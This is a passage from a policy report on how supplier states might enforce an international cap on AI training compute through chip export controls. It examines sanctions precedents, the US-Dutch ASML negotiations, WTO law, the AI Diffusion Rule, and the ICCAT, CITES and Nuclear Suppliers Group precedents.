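The middle power has money, engineers and a national AI programme, and it relies on one of the supplier states for its defence. The most encouraging precedents are South Korea and Taiwan, which Hufbauer says gave up their pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s under the threat of sanctions alone. Both depended heavily on the United States for their security, so they stood to lose much more than trade. The middle power might give in too, especially if the suppliers offered it access to AI services or a security guarantee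 in return.

India and Pakistan are the discouraging precedents. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, even though US law required sanctions against them if they did. Each saw the other as a threat, and Congress soon softened the law to protect American farm exports. A middle power with a dangerous neighbour might likewise see AI as necessary for its security, and its customers and allies would lobby for exceptions to the embargo. Cutting off chip supplies would be unreliable if the limit on computing power were low, because a rich state could easily afford the few hundred smuggled chips needed to exceed it.

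The great-power holdout makes its own chips, sees AI as central to its security and regards the main supplier states as rivals. Hufbauer observes that the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia have not been amenable to Western sanctions. If the holdout is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can also veto UN support for the embargo. It can retaliate by restricting its exports, as China did with rare earths, so the supplier states may tire of the dispute before it does.

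Supplier states could still slow this holdout by withholding EUV machines, memory and finished chips. They might gain several years, during which its government could come to fear advanced AI enough to accept a limit for its own reasons. The sanctions record gives little reason to expect trade pressure alone to make it accept one.

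## Who could hold the supplier states to the limit?

Export controls restrict buyers abroad, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, the state with the most power over chip supply. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate puts 72 per cent of this compute in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. Its estimate for May 2025 put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that China's share fell.

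If the 72 per cent also applies to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States has about 14.4 million. On the earlier assumptions, these chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in two days if they could all work on one run. Stopping every new delivery would hardly help, because if a fifth of the chips wore out each year, the stock would take about 23 years to fall to 80,000, at which point the same run would take a year.

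Other suppliers therefore can't deny the United States the means to break any of the proposed limits. They could only try to coerce it by threatening the future growth of its AI industry.

### The US-Dutch negotiations over ASML

From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling DUV immersion machines to China. The controls sorted machines by overlay error, which measures how far a new layer of the pattern can be misaligned with the one below. The table is based on Dylan's account.

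| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States controls 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks its allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the issue with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands announces licences for machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands allows ASML to keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
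| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over Dutch machines with an error of 1.5 to 2.4 nm if they have any American content and will make advanced chips |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes ASML's licences for two of its best models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires its own licences for the 1.5 to 2.4 nm machines, so the American claim lapses |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its foreign direct product rule to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

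Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments who had worked on the negotiations, and coded their answers to questions such as whether the Dutch would have acted when they did without American pressure. He treats ASML as a "most likely" case. If the strongest chokepoint held by any middle power (a state much weaker than the United States or China) gives its holder no leverage, weaker chokepoints probably don't either.

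Some evidence does suggest leverage. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, and a senior Commerce Department official called this a "down payment" on allied support. ASML also gained time, reportedly shipping 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of its DUV immersion sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

Dylan, however, concludes from the interviews that ASML alone gives the Netherlands little leverage over Washington. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory, and the Netherlands revoked the licences soon after Washington learned of the shipments. The former US officials said they could have imposed the foreign direct product rule from the start. They held back mainly to protect the alliance, and partly because foreign companies might design American parts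 out of their products. None of them mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

Dylan has published only a preview of the paper so far, and former officials have reasons to remember their own side as in control. The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the case shows that Washington didn't fear such a threat, but not what withholding them would have achieved. The Biden administration also valued its alliances highly, and a government that valued them less would have had even less reason to hold back.

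### Three conditions for leverage

According to Dylan, a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing the supply would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. It can withstand retaliation for long enough, both in the same supply chain and in other areas such as finance or defence.

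The table applies these conditions to a refusal to supply the United States. The entries are judgements based on the supply chain described earlier.

| Supplier | Hard to replace? | Would the United States lose more? | Could it withstand retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Possibly, in the first months | No |
| South Korea | Mostly, though Micron also makes HBM | Doubtful | Unlikely |
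| Japan | Yes, for some materials | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Netherlands | Yes, but the effect takes years | No | Unlikely |
| All four together | Yes, for years | Possibly | Doubtful |

Taiwan could do the most damage, because a refusal by TSMC would stop the supply of most new American AI chips within about three months. But TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers, and Taiwan depends on American weapons and political support against China, which claims the island. Taiwan would therefore be risking its survival if it slowed down the American AI industry.

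South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung sold roughly $27 billion of HBM in 2025, much of it for American chips. A refusal would put that business at risk and let Micron charge more for its memory. The United States also has defence treaties with South Korea and Japan and stations troops in both countries.

The Netherlands and Japan would struggle to put pressure on the United States because American AI chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which already have their ASML machines. If the Dutch refused new machines to factories in the United States, they would slow American chipmaking over several years. To affect AI chips sooner, the Dutch would have to stop repairing TSMC's machines, and Japan would have to withhold photoresist from TSMC. Either step would hurt Taiwan first. The Netherlands would also be putting ASML at risk, which spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands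 and the rest of the EU. ASML also depends on American parts, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for defence through NATO.

The four supplier states could close most of the gaps if they acted together. Taiwan would withhold processors and packaging, and South Korea would withhold memory. The Netherlands and Japan would keep Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona factories from expanding to replace those supplies. The first condition would then hold for years.

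The second condition is harder to judge because both sides would lose so much. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) finds that Taiwan and Mexico account for about half of US trade in such products. But a broad disruption might hurt China more. Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

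The third condition remains the main obstacle. All four states depend on the United States for their security, and joining forces does little to reduce it. Washington could also offer one of them better terms for leaving the coalition, as the Soviet Union did with Argentina during the grain embargo. Taiwan, whose participation matters most, would be the easiest to frighten.

These governments are moving closer to Washington on chips. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping meant to secure the AI supply chain. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration, according to AFP's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025), and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan and the European Union among the guests. The aim is to compete with China, as Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) explains, and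 that aim does not require a limit on American compute.

### The case for a chip producers' alliance

The strongest argument for collective action by chipmaking states can be built from Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a "Chip Producers Alliance", though they propose an alliance that includes the United States, not a coalition against it. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would coordinate ceilings on the output of high-performance chips, and each would divide its quota among its own manufacturers.

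The proposal is modelled partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need. Another model is OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above a set level and would record every batch of wafers, so that inspectors could compare the records with factory output and shipments. A company that broke the rules could lose its licence or its access to lithography machines, rare earths and design software.

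A quota has two advantages over an embargo. It limits American buyers without singling them out, since TSMC would make fewer chips for everyone. Chipmakers might also profit from the scarcity. If they cut output by 20 per cent and prices rose by more than 25 per cent, their revenue would increase. Refusing to sell to Americans would not compensate them in this way.

But the United States would have to accept a quota that held back its own companies. If it refused, the other members would face the same retaliation as under an embargo. High prices would also tempt each member to exceed its quota, as OPEC's members have often done. Scarce chips would go to the buyers who could pay most, many of them American, so the American share of the world's compute might even rise. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on political will and international cooperation that governments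 have yet to show.

They also describe technology that could give other states some control over chips already in American data centres. With "model locking", the chip encrypts a model during training so that nobody can use it elsewhere without a key. The system could require several parties to release the key jointly. If TSMC built such locks into every new chip, foreign governments could block the release of an American model without stopping any chip sales. The developer could still use the model on the original machines, however. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the locks need one to five years of development. Washington would also have to tolerate them.

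Other researchers recommend less ambitious aims for middle powers. Chatham House considers aligning deliberately with either the United States or China the most coherent path for many of them. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, is more optimistic about what Europe, Japan and South Korea could achieve together, but it wants them to build bargaining power without giving up valuable partnerships. It sees their best opportunity in robotics and industrial AI.

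### Restraint under American law

The US government could limit American compute far more easily than any foreign supplier could. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a regulator would have few owners to watch. It could also demand their records, prosecute them and protect employees who reported a breach.

But the same government can change the rules, as it did with the H200, when it issued a new rule within two months of the president's announcement. A compute limit that rested only on such a rule could disappear just as fast. A limit passed by Congress would be harder to repeal, though a president could still fail to enforce it.

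Physical controls have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on cutting the power to a monitored data centre as a last resort, because one operator can shut down all the centre's chips from a single point. In an American data centre, that works only if the operator or the US government wants to stop the run.

### The threat to resume

The United States and China could also restrain each other by each threatening to resume large training runs if the other did. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would need this threat, because either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The threat is more credible than an embargo because a state that resumes training gives up no sales and may feel it has no choice once its rival has started.

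A simple calculation shows when the threat would work. Suppose that each month of mutual restraint is worth v to a state, compared with a race. If the state cheats, it gains an extra b per month until its rival notices after d months. Both then resume training, and the cheat loses v per month for the T months that the agreement would otherwise have lasted. Cheating pays if:

b × d > v × T

If b is 4, v is 1 and the agreement would have lasted another 60 months, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than 15 months. If v is 0.2, the threshold falls to three months.

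The United States may well have a low v, because it would enter a race with about seven times as much compute as China. If each country could use all its chips for one run, the United States would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about 20 days and China in about five months. China's threat would therefore matter little to a US government that cared mainly about staying ahead. It would matter much more to one that feared losing control of such a model, whoever built it, because China would be only a few months behind. China would have more to lose from a race, but it might object to an agreement that froze the American lead in chips.

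The formula also assumes that the benefits of cheating build up gradually. If a single forbidden model gave its owner a decisive advantage, even certain retaliation would come too late. An agreement could slow a breach by keeping chips in separate clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs ten months for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, though developers might find ways to link several clusters. Forethought, a research group, mentions the more drastic idea of placing American data centres where they would be easy to attack, for instance in space. Other states could then stop a breach by force, but few governments would agree to expose their data centres this way, and it would make a war over AI easier to start.

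Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so there is no good estimate of d. Smaller suppliers could help shorten d, which would be much less risky than refusing to sell. South Korea, for example, could give both governments its memory makers' delivery records, which would help each side estimate how many new AI chips the other could have.

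Unlike America's allies, China could also answer an American breach with the rare-earth controls that won it concessions in 2025, at least until other countries had built enough mines and refineries. It comes closer than any ally to meeting Dylan's three conditions, because the United States can't quickly replace Chinese rare earths and doesn't provide China's defence.

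## Would the trade restrictions be lawful and accepted?

World trade law limits how supplier states can use their chokepoints. All of them belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei, and so do most of the states that buy AI chips. A ban on selling chips to non-parties would break two rules in the WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), so it would be lawful only if it fell under an exception.

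### Two rules against an embargo

Article XI of the GATT forbids WTO members to restrict exports to one another by any means "other than duties, taxes or other charges". It expressly covers export licences, and WTO panels treat a licence as a restriction if officials are free to refuse it. A state may restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage at home. But the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, ruled in 2012 that this exception covers only measures to meet a temporary need, and a compute limit might have to last for decades.

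Under Article I, a member that gives buyers in one country an advantage, such as a lower export tax or an easier licence, must give the same advantage to buyers of similar goods in every other member. Supplier countries therefore couldn't get around Article XI by taxing exports to non-parties more heavily than exports to parties. The US Constitution forbids export taxes in any case.

In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against China's export quotas on rare earths. China said the quotas conserved a scarce resource, but the judges found that they served industrial policy, and China abandoned them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, an EU member, now restrict exports of chipmaking machines. If those restrictions were challenged, the winners of the 2014 case would have to justify the kind of measure they had opposed.

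### The exception for life and health

Article XX lets a state break the other rules for certain purposes, including protecting human life or health and conserving exhaustible natural resources. The state must also show that it doesn't apply the measure as a disguised restriction on trade, or in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries in similar conditions.

The United States failed this last test in a case known as US-Shrimp. It had banned shrimp from countries that didn't make their fishing fleets protect sea turtles as American fleets had to, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation but objected to how American officials had applied it:

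- They demanded essentially the same turtle programme everywhere, whatever the local conditions.
- They negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort to negotiate one with the four complainants.
- They gave some countries three years to adapt and others four months.
- They rejected applicants without a hearing or written reasons.

The United States then agreed to accept any comparably effective programme and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001, although the talks had not yet produced a treaty. A state may therefore shut out countries that have agreed to nothing, provided it has negotiated seriously and lets them qualify in their own way.

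A state defending a chip embargo would have to show that the embargo was necessary to protect life. The science need not be settled, since the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in a 2001 case on asbestos that governments may rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. But asbestos had already killed people, whereas nobody has observed the catastrophe that a compute limit is meant to prevent. A complainant could also propose a less restrictive alternative, such as selling chips to data centres that allow inspections. The defending state would then have to explain why inspections weren't enough.

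Exceptions for favoured customers would weaken the defence. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because mosquitoes breed in waste tyres, but exempted its neighbours in a trade bloc. It lost the resulting trade case in 2007, partly because this exemption had nothing to do with health. A supplier would face the same objection if it denied chips to most non-parties but sold them to one for revenue or minerals, or if its own companies trained models above the ceiling.

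### A widely ratified treaty or a few suppliers?

Under these rulings, a treaty's trade restrictions are more likely to be lawful if any state can join the treaty and outsiders who comply are exempt, as under the Montreal Protocol. In *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a lawyer at an environmental campaign group argues that WTO rules allow such treaties to restrict trade with non-parties if the restrictions match those among the parties. This is an informed opinion and not settled law, because no WTO panel has ruled on a trade ban required by an environmental treaty.

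Mirroring is harder for chips than for CFCs, because members of a compute agreement would keep trading chips among themselves. They would have to show that they sell to one another only on conditions a non-party could also meet, such as staying under the compute ceiling and opening its data centres to inspection.

An exemption also creates a route for evasion. The CITES treaty on endangered species lets members trade with a non-member country whose officials issue comparable permits. De Anzizu recounts that wildlife traders used non-members to make illegal goods look legal. The members responded by accepting permits only from non-members that had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible. An exempted chip buyer would need at least as much scrutiny.

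A few suppliers acting alone would have a weaker case under Article XX, particularly if they had written the conditions themselves and had not offered to negotiate seriously with other states. They would probably rely on national security instead.

### What counts as national security?

Article XXI lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods supplied to a military establishment, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations" (full text in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). A separate clause covers duties under the UN Charter. The WTO's agreement on services has a very similar exception, which would matter for limits on renting out chips.

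For decades governments avoided testing this article in court. Then Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless they entered from Belarus, and banned some of them altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that each state alone decides what its security requires and that the panel hearing the case had no authority to review its decision. It didn't try to show that the measures were consistent with trade rules.

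In 2019 the panel rejected that argument and ruled for Russia anyway. Its decision, *Russia-Traffic in Transit*, requires a defending state to show four things:

1. A war or an emergency existed. The panel decides this for itself, and ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough.
2. The state took the measure during that emergency.
3. The state has identified its essential security interests in good faith. It must explain them more fully if the situation is far from armed conflict.
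4. The measure could plausibly protect those interests.

The state itself judges whether the measure is necessary. The standard for plausibility is low, because a passage quoted in *The Russia-Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) requires only that measures be "not implausible". The article *Separating the political from the economic* calls the panel's reasoning on this point circular and argues for a stricter assessment.

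Later panels took a narrower view of what counts as an emergency. In December 2022 they rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and of a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong, because they judged neither situation grave enough to qualify.

A supplier could probably justify refusing chips to a state it was close to war with. It would struggle to justify refusing them to Brazil merely because Brazil had not joined a treaty, unless governments came to regard advanced AI itself as an emergency. The clause on military supplies would cover chips for an army's data centre more easily than chips for a bank. Nuclear suppliers have a firmer legal position because the article names nuclear materials but not chips. A binding UN Security Council resolution would remove most of the doubt, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

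### China's complaint and the missing court of appeal

China challenged the US chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, two months after they began (case DS615). The US trade representative's case record, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the rules China relied on: Articles I and XI of the GATT, the GATT article on how governments publish and administer trade rules, and agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China argued Washington had stretched the concept of national security too far. China's commerce ministry also said the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to the Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

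China had taken a more cautious position in the Russian case, arguing that panels may review a security claim but should use "extreme caution" and respect a state's discretion over its own interests (Weiler and colleagues). The United States argued that panels couldn't review such claims at all.

The complaint was a request for consultations, the first step in a dispute. USTR lists the case as pending, and its last entries are from February 2023, when the United States answered requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the talks. China appears not to have asked for a panel. If it did, it would have a good chance of proving that the controls restrict exports and discriminate against it, so a ruling would probably depend on Article XXI. The American defence became harder to make after Washington began licensing H200 sales to China.

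Even a clear Chinese victory at the WTO might change nothing. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. A panel's ruling doesn't become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The WTO counted 25 disputes stalled this way at the end of 2022. The United States has also appealed its losses in the disputes over steel and Hong Kong labels.

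The smaller supplier countries are more exposed to legal challenge than the United States. The European Union and Japan, unlike the United States, have joined China and others in a substitute arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling against Dutch controls on ASML's machines more easily than against American controls on Nvidia's chips. If the Netherlands lost the case but kept its controls, China could seek permission to retaliate against European goods. The main benefit of a lawful design would be to help keep America's partners in the embargo.

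### Legal is not the same as legitimate

A restriction is legitimate here if the governments subject to it accept it as right and not merely as unavoidable. An embargo can be lawful without being legitimate in this sense. Acceptance probably depends on which governments wrote the rule, whether it also binds them, whether other governments can qualify for better treatment, and whether those that qualify gain anything.

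The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, did poorly by these standards. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy practically none. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap.

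The United States wrote the rule alone. American companies had to keep at least half their AI compute at home and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The rule restricted where they could build but did not cap the total compute they could own.

Companies from middle-tier countries could apply for higher caps of up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They needed approval from four US departments and had to show that they were removing Chinese companies from their supply chains. Countries had no published path into the top tier, and CSIS recommended creating one.

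Some governments would have gained, since buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. Others would have lost access they already had. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, because developers there planned to expand data centres from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were in the same tier as Yemen.

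According to CSIS, the rule was meant to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind a frontier that it set at 10²⁶ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would reach that figure in about two months. The cap therefore could not enforce a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP by itself, although it was strict enough to offend governments.

### Why Washington dropped the rule

Countries in the restricted tiers objected strongly, as did Nvidia and AMD, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president told the US Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on American AI. A European Commission spokesperson said that EU countries were no security risk and should be able to buy chips without limits.

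The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which was due to take effect two days later. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that the administration planned to negotiate access country by country instead, and that within hours Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia. CSIS had expected the new administration to keep and even expand the rule.

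Foreign resentment was only one of several reasons for dropping the rule, and the companies' lost sales may have mattered more. The rule was never put into practice, so we can't know whether middle-tier governments would have complied, turned to China or pooled their efforts to build a modest AI industry of their own, as CSIS thought they might. Its withdrawal does show that a supplier may abandon an unpopular restriction before any target has had to defy it.

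Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the formal repeal came in the November 2026 rule on remote access. That rule added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, which both reacted politely. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government stressed its rule of law and said it doesn't condone companies using their ties to the country to break other states' laws. Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply" while his government sought talks, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the rule could reduce Malaysia's growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027.

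Malaysia gives up little by complying in this way, and may be doing so more because of American power than because it agrees. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes an adviser who expects the burden to fall on local traders, telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Exempting American-owned recipients also invites suspicion that the rule is industrial policy, the same suspicion that defeated China's defence of its rare-earth quotas.

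### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is openly unequal, yet nearly every state has joined it. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, and all other members promise never to acquire any. In return, those members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member agrees to negotiate on disarmament. Other governments insisted on adding the disarmament article, which early American and Soviet drafts did not include.

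India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and has long called it discriminatory. Many members complain that the nuclear powers have not pursued disarmament as they promised, and 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Suppliers also undermined the rewards of membership in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, let India buy civilian nuclear technology although it had tested weapons and stayed outside the NPT. States that had given up nuclear weapons to obtain the same trade could reasonably feel cheated.

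| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules? | Governments, by negotiation | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union, with changes by others | The United States |
| Do they bind the authors? | Yes, and rich countries first | Partly | Hardly |
| Can outsiders qualify? | Yes, by joining or complying | Yes, but not as nuclear powers | Companies could, but countries had no clear path |
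| What do they gain? | Trade, extra time and, for poorer countries, money | Civilian technology and some assurance about their neighbours | A limited supply of chips |

A compute limit could be fairer than the NPT, because the same ceiling could apply to every country. But it would preserve an unequal starting position. American companies would keep most of the world's chips, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using models that already exceed its ceiling, most of them American or Chinese. Poorer states might see an equal ceiling much as India saw the NPT's 1967 cut-off date.

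### What a fairer embargo would cost

Supplier states could guarantee members a supply of chips, much as the NPT promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology. Guaranteeing 10,000 H100-equivalents to each of 100 members would take 1 million in total, about 5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. CSIS values 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, so the chips would cost about $25 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Poor members would need help to pay for them, much as developing countries received help from the Multilateral Fund to replace CFCs.

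The security risk of guaranteeing chips to members depends on the ceiling. A member with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, although ten members that pooled their chips could do it in ten months. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, each member could break the limit in three days. Generous guarantees are therefore safer under a high ceiling, while a low one would require close monitoring of every chip supplied to win support.

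A guarantee would also require supplier countries to deliver chips during a shortage instead of serving their own companies first. They could no longer withhold a member's chips to win concessions on tariffs or minerals. American governments have valued both freedoms, so they may be more reluctant to give them up than to spend the money.

Fair procedure can also delay enforcement. US-Shrimp suggests that suppliers should give a state reasons and a hearing before they cut it off. If 10,000 H100s kept running in the state's data centres during a 90-day appeal, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppliers could stop deliveries at once and hear the appeal afterwards, but this would not affect the chips already installed.

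Guaranteed access to rented computing power would be safer, because an operator can cut off a customer who approaches the limit. But it would be worth less to governments that want their own chips so that no foreign supplier can cut them off.

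## Which tasks would still need a common body?

If fairness requires a hearing before suppliers cut off a state, the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea could each hold their own, but they might reach different conclusions. Judging a breach is one of eight tasks involved in enforcing a compute limit, and some are much easier than others for states to do separately. The entries in the table are judgements.

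| Task | Could supplier states do it separately? | What goes wrong if they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Set and revise the limit | Yes, in their own export rules | Buyers don't know which limit to meet |
| Collect data | Only on their own exports | Chips vanish between two countries' records |
| Detect a breach | Partly, through intelligence agencies | Some suppliers keep selling because they haven't seen the evidence |
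| Judge a breach | Yes, but they also judge themselves | One supplier clears a state that another condemns |
| Choose a penalty | Yes | The target moves its orders to the mildest supplier |
| Apply the penalty | Yes | A supplier that doesn't apply it gains sales |
| Lift the penalty | Yes, but unreliably | A target that complies may stay cut off |
| Share the costs | No | The suppliers that lose most drop out |

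A lenient supplier undermines a strict one if both sell the same thing, such as high-bandwidth memory. If they control different steps in chipmaking, the strict one can still obstruct production.

Strict controls at one step of the supply chain help deny chips to a target, but they can make it harder to coerce the target into complying, because it then needs every supplier to resume sales. Suppose the target expects that, if it complies, each of four suppliers will resume sales with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that all four will resume is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A joint promise that was 80 per cent credible would almost double that chance.

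Governments already divide these tasks between themselves and a common body when they restrict trade in tuna, wildlife and nuclear technology.

### Tuna from ships outside the quota system

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch quotas for its members. In the 1990s, ships registered in Belize, Honduras and Panama, which were not members, fished for bluefin tuna in its waters. Hosch (2016) explains in *Trade Measures to Combat IUU Fishing* that members identified these ships from documents that importers had begun to demand for each shipment. The country where the ship was registered had to validate each document. The documents did little to improve trade statistics, but they showed who was catching the fish.

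ICCAT warned the three countries in 1995. A year later it reviewed trade data, ship sightings and port inspections, and called on its members to ban imports of their bluefin. Each member then had to write the ban into its own law. The US National Marine Fisheries Service announced the American ban in August 1997, although the United States imported no bluefin from these countries. The agency wanted to close a potential market and support the action it expected from Japan, which bought about 90 per cent of the world's bluefin harvest. With no imports to stop, the United States would probably not have acted without ICCAT's common decision.

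Panama received extra time to comply. It stopped registering bluefin ships for ICCAT's waters, cut its register to 85 licensed fishing vessels and joined ICCAT in December 1998. ICCAT lifted the ban in 1999, though it noted evidence that some Panamanian ships might still be breaking the rules. Honduras cancelled the registrations of ships that ICCAT had denounced, according to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

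Tuna exports from Belize and Honduras had almost stopped by 2002. Belize later joined ICCAT, and its exports gradually resumed. Honduras also joined, but its exports did not recover, and Hosch thinks its former ships probably registered elsewhere. A compute agreement could face a similar problem if a data-centre company responded to a ban by moving its chips to another non-party.

In 2006 ICCAT adopted a more detailed procedure. Each year a committee names offending states, and ICCAT sends them its reasons and evidence. They have until 30 days before the annual meeting to reply, and at the meeting ICCAT may recommend a ban. If the state is a member, ICCAT should normally try cutting its quotas first. The committee reviews every ban yearly and recommends lifting it if the state has corrected the problem. If the state offends again, ICCAT can act without waiting for the annual cycle.

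National governments still cause delays in both applying and lifting restrictions. The European Union began applying ICCAT's bans only in 1998. ICCAT recommended lifting its restrictions on Bolivia and Georgia in 2011, but the United States did not lift them until August 2012, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Lifting Trade Restrictive Measures* (2012).

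### Wildlife suspensions that no treaty text requires

The CITES secretariat assesses whether countries are complying with the endangered-species treaty and can bring cases to the Standing Committee, a group of member governments. The committee may recommend that all members suspend trade with a country in one species or in every species the treaty covers. Members then stop the trade at their own borders. After a review of national wildlife laws, for example, the committee recommended that members suspend commercial trade with Comoros and Ecuador, according to a CITES meeting record.

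Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, points out that the treaty does not oblige members to follow these recommendations. More than 30 were nevertheless in place in January 2024, for reasons such as missing annual reports, inadequate laws and poorly controlled trade. No government has challenged a CITES compliance measure at the World Trade Organization. Scanlon believes that the process has made countries implement the treaty much faster, though he does not compare it with a version without trade sanctions.

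A CITES review found trade suspensions that had lasted more than 10 or even 20 years. The countries often wanted them lifted but lacked money or technical expertise. Of 24 countries with suspensions older than two years, only four had laws generally considered adequate. A poor country that hosted data centres could likewise remain under embargo if it had nobody able to audit them. Paying for auditors would cost supplier states far less than a long embargo.

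### An exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Is the NSG a Formal Intergovernmental Organisation?* explains that the group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna circulates its documents and helps organise meetings. Members agree on export guidelines by consensus, and each decides on its own licences. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they also follow a "no undercut" policy, meant to stop one member from making a sale that another has refused.

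From 1992 the guidelines barred most nuclear sales to countries, such as India, that kept part of their nuclear programme closed to international inspectors. The United States proposed an exception for India, which the group's 45 members debated in Vienna in September 2008. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that six countries, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, led calls for trade to end if India tested another weapon. After heavy American lobbying, the last of them gave way on the third day. Pacific Forum, a think tank, adds that China's delegation missed that day's meeting.

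The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) based the exception on commitments that India had made, including its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, but did not specify that a test would end the trade. Any concerned member can call a meeting, but the group acts by consensus, so any member can also block a joint decision to cut India off. New Zealand declared that it expected a test to void the exception, while India had demanded an exception without such a condition. The members so approved the same text with different ideas of what would end the exception. India has not tested since 1998, so the disagreement has had no practical consequences so far.

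France and Russia had already negotiated preliminary nuclear agreements with India and expected to sign them within weeks. The group narrowed the exception in 2011 by allowing exports of uranium-enrichment and fuel-reprocessing technology only to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Dawn reported.

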